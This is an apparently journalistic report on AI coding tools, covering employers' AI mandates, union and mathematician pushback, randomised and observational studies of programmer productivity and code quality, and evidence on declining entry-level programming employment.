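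Employers can enforce these rules through monitoring. They usually buy coding tools through a company account, which shows administrators who has used them and how recently. These records can show that someone never opened the tool, but not whether it helped. A programmer who prefers to work by hand can meet a usage target by asking an agent a few pointless questions each morning, while a colleague who uses it once a week for something difficult looks slow to adopt it.

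Covert resistance seems fairly common. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 1,600 US knowledge workers that Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, commissioned from the research firm Workplace Intelligence and published in March 2025. Of the 800 respondents who were not executives, 31% admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy, for example by refusing to use its tools. But the survey covered office workers in general rather than programmers, and Writer benefits if executives worry about slow adoption. "Undermining" can also mean anything from sabotage to ignoring a chatbot that works poorly.

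### Union clauses and employees' letters

An American programmer who refuses alone to follow an AI mandate has little protection, because most US employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act jointly over working conditions, even without a union, so programmers can safely petition together against a mandate. But the Act generally doesn't protect people who stay at work while refusing part of the job, even if they ignore the mandate together.

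A recognised union can require the employer to bargain. About 300 game testers at ZeniMax, which belongs to Microsoft, reached an interim agreement on AI in December 2023 through the Communications Workers of America. The agreement requires ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and to negotiate over the effects if the union asks. In June 2025 the testers ratified a full contract that included protections concerning AI.

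Suppose ZeniMax wanted an agent to take over routine checks of whether a game crashes. Under the interim agreement it would have to tell the union, which could ask for retraining, a limit on dismissals, or a rule that a tester reviews the agent's reports. Management could still introduce the agent, but the clause gives workers time and a chance to negotiate. The Advisory Group hoped to get roughly the same from OpenAI, except that ZeniMax is legally required to keep its side. The testers also had an unusually accommodating employer. While Microsoft was seeking regulators' approval to buy another games company, Activision Blizzard, it had agreed not to oppose the union.

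Programmers without a union have mostly written letters. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed one accusing the company of rushing into AI at the expense of democracy, jobs and the climate. They wanted Amazon to power its data centres with clean energy, not to let its AI be used for surveillance or mass deportation, and to give ordinary staff a say in how it used AI and made any related job cuts. But Amazon had no legal duty to negotiate with them.

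### The companies' case

AI companies argue that everyone benefits when they publish mathematical results. OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes proof with the Lean code, said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize, and argued that the public should know how fast AI is improving. If it had kept the October results secret to spare mathematicians' feelings, people would have spent years on questions it had already answered. The Advisory Group itself wanted labs to release significant results as soon as possible.

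This is a good defence of publishing, but it doesn't answer all of the organisers' complaints. OpenAI could have published the same theorems with better citations and a full account of its failures. The defence also doesn't justify keeping the model private while publishing the results, although the company can reply that it needs time to make a powerful system safe to release.

Employers defend AI mandates by pointing to competition. If a rival's programmers produce 40% more with AI, a company that lets its own staff opt out may lose customers and eventually have to cut jobs anyway, though people dispute whether the gains are that large. Lütke also presented the mandate as good for his staff, telling them that people who stopped learning would stagnate.

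Competition explains why an employer wants more output, but not why it needs to track how often programmers log in to AI tools. If AI makes programmers much faster, those who avoid it will fall behind on measures the employer already cares about, and it can use those measures to judge them. Requiring AI use makes more sense as a temporary way to get people through the awkward first weeks with a new tool. Competition also gives programmers a reason to organise across a whole industry, since a company can accept limits on AI more easily when its rivals face the same ones. Such an agreement would still not cover rivals abroad.

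### What each profession can withhold

Mathematicians have had some success in getting companies to make small changes. Between August and October they got a corrected press release, a cancelled sponsorship, an independent group that OpenAI listens to, and a pledge of money. The company gave up little in each case. Mathematicians did not get the labs to open their training data, share their best models or stop working on open problems.

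This is probably because mathematicians bring AI companies more reputation than income. A company dislikes seeing 25 Fields medallists complain in *Le Monde*, but its customers, who mostly pay for other things, may not care. Mathematicians can also refuse to work for the labs, but this only hurts the labs if nearly all of them refuse. Jacob Tsimerman has already gone to OpenAI, and a lab needs only a few good mathematicians to choose problems and explain the results.

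Mathematicians could trade their help for better terms instead of withholding it. Harvard CMSA's October summit recommended lasting partnerships with industry and government, guided by mathematicians, to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. Such partnerships would give AI labs a reason to keep negotiating. But a department that depends on a company's money or computing power will find it harder to withdraw its help.

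Programmers could do far more damage than mathematicians could, because their employers sell what they make. If the engineers who keep a payment system running stopped work together, the company would notice within days. But few programmers can credibly threaten this. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and membership is even rarer in computing. Programmers long had little need for unions because they could find another job if they were unhappy. Layoffs make that harder, and coding agents could do some of the work during a strike, although someone who knew the system would still have to supervise them.

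Job security also affects who is willing to speak. The Fields medallists, most of whom hold posts they can't easily be removed from, signed with their full names, while Amazon's employees hid theirs. The people with the most economic power over AI companies and employers often risk the most by using it in public. Those who can speak freely have less of that power, and can mainly withhold their approval.

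## Does AI make programmers more productive?

Employers who require AI usually justify the requirement by citing higher output, and many programmers who work with coding agents say the gains are large. The 2025 trial that Creative Commons cited found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but METR, the evaluator that ran it, now thinks newer tools probably speed programmers up. Nobody knows by how much, because researchers disagree about what to count and struggle to find programmers who will still work without AI for comparison.

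### Problems of measurement

Lines of code are easy to count, but a longer program doesn't necessarily do more. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a practitioner describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the old rate. The practitioner says they have no way to put a price on it. Pull requests are closer to a unit of useful work, though a programmer can split one job into several.

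Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every model considered. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, which sceptics doubt.

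Speedups can also overstate how much value AI adds, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An agent might take an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher two working days. That makes her 16 times as fast at the task, even if she would never have bothered with it without AI. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

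Even those lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know how badly people estimate their own gains from AI, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The tools also change faster than researchers can study them. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised trials, but all 14 appeared between 2022 and 2025. Most published estimates therefore concern autocomplete and chatbots rather than agents that can work on their own for hours.

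### Three field experiments with autocomplete

Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave a random subset of their developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. The companies designed and ran these experiments themselves, according to MIT Sloan, and economists analysed the data.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about 6% to 46%. Results also differed between firms. The researchers' earlier estimates, quoted in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding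 Era* (2026), were 12.9–21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the autocomplete tool and gained more from it. Access was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that autocomplete helped developers finish more tasks in ordinary jobs. The evidence is now mostly of historical interest because coding agents do a different kind of work.

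### METR's randomised trial

METR tried to avoid the problem of counting output by timing tasks that programmers had chosen in advance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The trial ran as follows:

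1. A developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. If it allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request. Another developer typically reviewed it, and the first made any changes the reviewer wanted.
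5. The developer reported the total time, including the time spent on changes after review.

The researchers then divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it and subtracted 1, adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A result of −0.5 would mean AI halved the time.

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

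Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output, or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain.

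Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. The result is compatible with large gains on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the trial is no longer a good measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. Its finding about self-assessment is less dated, because people may misjudge their speed with better tools too.

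### The tasks nobody wanted to do by hand

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

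METR itself called these figures very weak evidence because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people who take part in a study differ from those who don't. Some developers would not join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruiting harder. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case the coin toss forced them to work without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

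An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ben has ten tasks that would each take him four hours by hand, or 40 hours in all. With AI, seven of them would take 3.8 hours each and the other three would take one hour each, for a total of 29.6 hours, a saving of 26%. But Ben is unwilling to do those three by hand, so he submits only the other seven to the trial, which finds a saving of 5%.

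A second hypothetical programmer, Carla, also has 40 hours of work and would halve it with AI, but she declines to take part. AI would cut the pair's total from 80 hours to 49.6, a saving of 38%, but the saving measured in the trial is still 5%. The fair coin toss doesn't prevent this bias, because the bias arises before the toss.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also found other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to manual work, and others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

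*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. This is far below the multiples that enthusiasts report, though no correction can be very reliable about people who never took part.

The first trial may have had the same bias. One participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did this too, the true slowdown in early 2025 was smaller than 19%, and there may have been none, since the low end of the confidence interval was already a slowdown of only 2%.

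Researchers could avoid the problem by setting the tasks themselves. Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, have registered an experiment that will do this and score each participant's work against a fixed list of requirements. It will also test whether AI helps less when the requirements come in an interview transcript, as they might from a real client. But set tasks leave out much of what makes real work slow, such as working with a large codebase that other people wrote.

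### What coding agents add

Studies of agents in 2026 mostly rely on company records. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April as the company introduced Claude Code and an agent version of Copilot. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted through the four months. This gain is in addition to any from the older AI tools these engineers already had.

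Engineers chose whether to use these tools rather than being assigned them at random. Among engineers offered the Copilot agent, those who already submitted two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who submitted none. Someone who starts using an agent at the beginning of a busy project will look more productive even if the agent has no effect. The researchers compared adopters' output with an estimate of what they would have produced without the agent, but this doesn't remove the problem as thoroughly as random assignment would. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

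A 24% gain in output is equivalent to a cut of about 19% in the time per pull request, which is close to the 18% cut METR found for its returning developers. The match may be a coincidence, since METR's interval was wide and the two studies measured different things. Still, neither result suggests that agents increased these programmers' output several times over.

Other studies have found larger gains. LeadDev reports that University of Chicago research on tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations found much higher output with the agent in the code editor Cursor. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, has the largest figures. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since by 2026 even apparent non-adopters might be using AI privately.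 Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

The gap between 24% and 180% comes partly from what the researchers counted. Commits are smaller than pull requests, and an agent working alone can make many commits. Microsoft's engineers also already had earlier AI tools.

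None of these figures accounts for the cost of the tools. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a press report that one Meta employee used an average of 281 billion tokens in 30 days. That would cost more than $1.4 million at the lowest list price for the model they assume. This is an extreme case, but employers have to weigh the cost of heavy use against the value of the extra code.

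### The quality of the code

Faster work is worth less if the code is hard to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents at different times. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), projects whose first AI tool was an agent sped up a lot, while those that had already used AI in the code editor hardly sped up at all. In both groups, automatic checkers gave about 18% more warnings about suspect code, and the code became 39% more complex, which makes it harder to follow.

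An earlier study of Cursor, which *A Few Pages of Markdown* also summarises, found a similar rise in warnings and complexity. Development sped up considerably at first, but the gain didn't last, and the worse code then slowed the projects down.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It followed 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents, and matched human ones, for 90 days after merging. Overall, the agents' code had fewer patterns associated with security holes, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. The agents differed more from each other than from people. Maintainers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, but reversed Devin's 1.3 times as often.

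These findings can be reconciled. If a team writes three times as much code and each line needs as much upkeep as before, total upkeep triples. A project can also become more tangled even if each change is sound. And 90 days is a short time in the life of a program, especially if nobody reviewed the code carefully at first. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that maintainers of public projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones and reviewed a smaller share of them, though that share was rising.

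The pull requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal* date from July 2025 or earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since, so each change probably has fewer faults today. But projects aren't necessarily easier to maintain, because agents also write more code.

### How gains shrink across a firm

Suppose the programmers on a team open 20 pull requests a week and have time to review 25. They start using agents and open twice as many, but they can still review only 25. Finished work therefore rises by only 25%, and 15 more pull requests join the queue every week. After ten weeks 150 are waiting, which is six weeks of reviewing. Meanwhile the surrounding code changes, and programmers have to revise work they thought they had finished. The team could clear the queue by skimming, but would later spend more time on the faults it let through.

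Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), individual developers were still producing more by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than developers' output. Faros has a commercial interest in these findings, since worried managers may buy its software, and its figures don't separate the effect of AI from other changes at these firms. But its results are consistent with those of Demirer and colleagues, who tracked the gains from writing code to the finished product.

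| What developers produced | After adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its main quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one of these can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human review matter equally, and both start at 1, then in a simplified version of one stage:

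output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and more code barely raises it further. This is a stricter version of the limit in the earlier example of a programmer who spends 40% of her time writing code. To raise output further, the firm has to speed up the human part too, perhaps by letting AI do some of the reviewing.

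Releases are an imperfect measure too. A team that releases a new version every month will probably keep doing so with AI but may put more into each one, so the 30% could understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues so also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps found almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to discover the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might lower costs instead of increasing the number of apps.

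### Faster research at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence for large gains comes from the AI lab Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Unlike most productivity studies, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast the company's models improved rather than how much code its staff wrote.

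METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

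METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Only the improvement in methods sped up, so it had to become two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress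 in methods depends on the square root of labour, so labour had to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour counted for 80% instead of 50%, the same calculation would give a speed-up of about 2.4 to 4 times before the last adjustment. Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own at around 12 times. METR gave those reports little weight because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system, and its 2025 trial is also a good reason to be cautious about them.

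The assessment is strong evidence that some gains from AI are real, but weak evidence about ordinary software work. Anthropic's staff have models that nobody outside the company can use, and many of the staff are experts in getting results from AI. Much of their work also has a clear score, which gives an agent the feedback it needs. A programmer at an insurance company more often has to find out what a vague request means, then get a security team to approve the change and train the people who will use it. METR warned that the index may not reflect progress on less well-defined work. The index also had no comparison group of similar researchers working without AI.

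### Which claims survive

Adopters are right that current agents let programmers produce more. The Microsoft study, the GitHub data and METR's follow-up all support this, and the best-understood bias in the follow-up makes AI look less useful than it is. A gain of 20% or more in merged pull requests is plausible for a typical programmer at a large company, and the gain may be much larger in new projects or for people who have reorganised their work around agents. However, the GitHub study does not support expecting 40% more finished software, because it did not find a 40% gain in either releases or app use. Claims of a tenfold gain rest mainly on self-reports and counts of code. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is the serious exception, but Anthropic is an unusual workplace.

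Refusers can no longer cite the 19% slowdown as evidence of what AI does today. The evidence better supports their claims that feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster, that agents can leave a project harder to maintain, and that much of the extra code never becomes software people use. They have a separate concern that programmers understand less of what they produce, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agents raise productivity while harming understanding.

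Better agents will probably weaken the complaint about quality first, since changes with fewer faults would also be quicker to review. The limits on a firm's output may take longer to ease, because someone still has to decide what to build, accept responsibility for it and persuade customers to use it.

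## Is AI reducing programmers' employment?

Employers can use productivity gains to cut staff or to produce more software, so productivity figures alone can't show what is happening to programmers' jobs. People debating the issue also tend to confuse four claims: that fewer programmers have jobs, that employers hire fewer beginners, that pay is falling, and that AI is the cause. The claim about beginners has by far the strongest support.

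### Two occupations with similar names

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who mainly write code to other people's specifications, separately from "software developers", who design systems and run projects. It expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). It expects software developer jobs to grow by 10%, or about 175,000, over the same period, according to DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026).

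The United States had about 121,000 computer programmers in 2024, so a 7% fall would eliminate about 8,500 jobs. That category had already been shrinking for two decades before ChatGPT appeared. A headline about the decline of "programmers" may refer to fewer than one in ten of the people most readers would call programmers. The forecasts are also uncertain because forecasters can't know how good coding agents will be in 2035.

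*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses a monthly survey of US households to measure employment in occupations that involve a lot of programming, whatever their titles. These occupations account for about 3.7% of US workers. Their employment was still growing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but The Decoder reports that the growth nearly halved.

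About a third of these coders work in IT services, so a slump in that industry could have caused the slowdown. Crane and Soto adjusted for how the industries that employ coders were doing, and the slowdown remained. They conclude that something hurt the occupation itself around the time ChatGPT appeared. Their adjustment can't identify the cause, and ChatGPT seems an unlikely one in 2023, when it couldn't do much of a programmer's job.

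ADP Research, part of a payroll company, found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Coding agents can't have caused this decline, because it came a year before Anthropic released Claude Code.

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for cheaper and better software has so far grown enough to increase developer employment, and that this pattern is continuing with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, also argue that coding agents will not replace the profession. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their use, which gives some reason to doubt that demand will keep up.

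### Job advertisements in late 2026

The job site Indeed publishes an index of US software development postings, set at 100 for February 2020. It peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and had recovered to 78.1 by October 2026, which was 28% above its low but still two-thirds below its peak. International Business Times also quotes a count by Extern, a job-tracking firm, of about 174,000 live "software engineer" postings in October, up from 139,000 in July.

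The recovery has mostly benefited experienced programmers. Software job postings rose by nearly 15% after Claude Code's release in February 2025, while job postings overall fell by 7%. Senior roles made up 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, and AI-related roles, some of them also senior, made up 37%, according to DoNews' summary of Indeed's figures. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes the same split between senior and junior developers.

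Technology companies seem less keen than employers in general to hire programmers. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) used openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and found in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Indeed's broader index kept rising, perhaps because banks, hospitals and government departments also hire programmers.

Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. AI makes them easier to write, and employers may post them without much intention of filling the jobs. The wider labour market was also weak. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%.

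### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on beginners comes from ADP's payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, nurses in the middle, and plumbers and cleaners in the least exposed.

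Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if employment there had grown as fast as in the other groups. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Only about half of the shortfall is jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

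Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the study does not support claims of mass job losses.

These figures cover all the exposed occupations together. For software developers alone, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The 2025 version of the study found that employment of the youngest developers was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. News reports in late 2026 still gave a fall of about 20%, which International Business Times dated from 2024. Because the starting date is unclear, the newer figure can't be used to judge whether the decline has sped up.

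The decline came from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave their employers. The harm is hard to see in layoff statistics because the typical person affected is a graduate who never got an offer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation, when the user hands over a task, or as collaboration, when the user works through it with the model. Employment of young workers declined more in occupations with more automation. A one-standard-deviation difference in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the association was weaker among older workers. Higher rates of collaboration were not associated with a decline. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office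 work wouldn't obviously follow the same pattern.

Base pay changed little by comparison. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small and not specific to the young. Young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the gap later narrowed. This may be because employers stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would increase average pay even if nobody got a raise. The records omit bonuses and shares, which are a large part of many programmers' pay. So the evidence doesn't show a general fall in programmers' wages, but it doesn't rule one out.

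ADP's clients are larger than the average US employer, and the study excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, so a programmer's move to a new start-up instead of a bank would look like a lost job. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, young people's employment grew only 2 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, and the true difference could be zero. ADP's comparable figure was 13 points. But in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the figures from the two sources were close, at 21 and 23 points, which makes the ADP result more trustworthy for programmers than for the whole economy.

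### Comparing jobs inside one firm

A struggling employer may hire fewer young programmers regardless of what AI can do. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, separately for each age group.

Suppose a retailer employs 100 young programmers and 50 young warehouse workers. Its sales fall, and a year later it employs 80 and 45. The 10% drop in warehouse workers roughly indicates how much the retailer cut back generally. If the number of programmers had also fallen by 10%, there would be 90. There are 80, which is 11% fewer than the general cutback would explain. The statistical model makes this kind of comparison across thousands of firms, month by month. Anything that affects all of a firm's young employees equally, such as lost customers or a bad manager, doesn't affect the result.

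The comparison doesn't remove the effects of anything that affects only the programmers. For example, the retailer may have cancelled a software project because borrowing became expensive, or moved its programming to India, while its warehouses carried on as before. In either case, the comparison would attribute the same 11% to AI exposure.

The researchers found little or no gap when they repeated the comparison for older employees. That helps rule out some explanations, since a firm that gave up on software would need fewer programmers of every age. But a firm that wants fewer programmers for any reason usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which affects beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs are more alike in how much they rely on new entrants.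 This makes a simple hiring freeze a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't tell us much about programmers, most of whom have degrees.

The within-firm results are also weaker than the headline figure. By June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed group, which includes software developers, was about 7% lower than in the least exposed group at the same firm. In the second most exposed group, it was about 11% lower. Under the 2025 version's stricter sample rules, the estimated gap for the most exposed group has shrunk from about 11% to 5% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The revision used better occupation codes as well as newer data. The smaller estimate is an important caveat when citing the study as proof that AI is replacing young programmers.

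### Studies of who actually uses AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify which firms use it. Using résumé and job-posting data on about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. They compared changes in junior and senior employment at adopters with those at other firms.

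Junior employment at the adopters began to fall behind that at other firms in the first quarter of 2023 and was roughly 8% lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Again, the adopters had mostly slowed hiring rather than dismissed people. But firms that advertise for AI specialists differ from other firms. They may have hired more heavily during the pandemic, or may be paying for their new AI team with money they used to spend on graduates. Early 2023 also seems too soon for AI to have been doing much of the juniors' work.

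Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found a very different result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then compared how earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived for users and non-users, and for workers whose employers did and did not encourage use. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

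The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had not harmed people who already had jobs by 2024. It is weaker evidence about graduates looking for a first job, and it doesn't cover the coding agents of 2026. Both studies could be right if employers kept the programmers they had and hired fewer new ones.

More recent studies mostly support the decline in junior hiring but don't establish its cause. A 2026 Census Bureau paper by Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, with fewer people starting entry-level jobs. Hyman and colleagues found tentative evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California, which suggests that the change may not be limited to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite both studies, also found the sharpest declines among exposed young workers in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may have more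 technology companies, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in the technology industry either.

### Rival explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund software that won't earn money for years. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI falling after the rate rises began but before ChatGPT appeared. AI can't have caused that part of the decline.

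Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. They compared employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the groups most and least exposed to AI, using firms present in the data since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Opportunities to work from home | −15 |
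| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 (could be zero) |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the result, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and gives most weight to industries such as construction, so it may miss how much software companies depend on low rates. Better evidence against interest rates as the main cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

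Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the adjusted figure of 9 points is closer to the effect of AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. These data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

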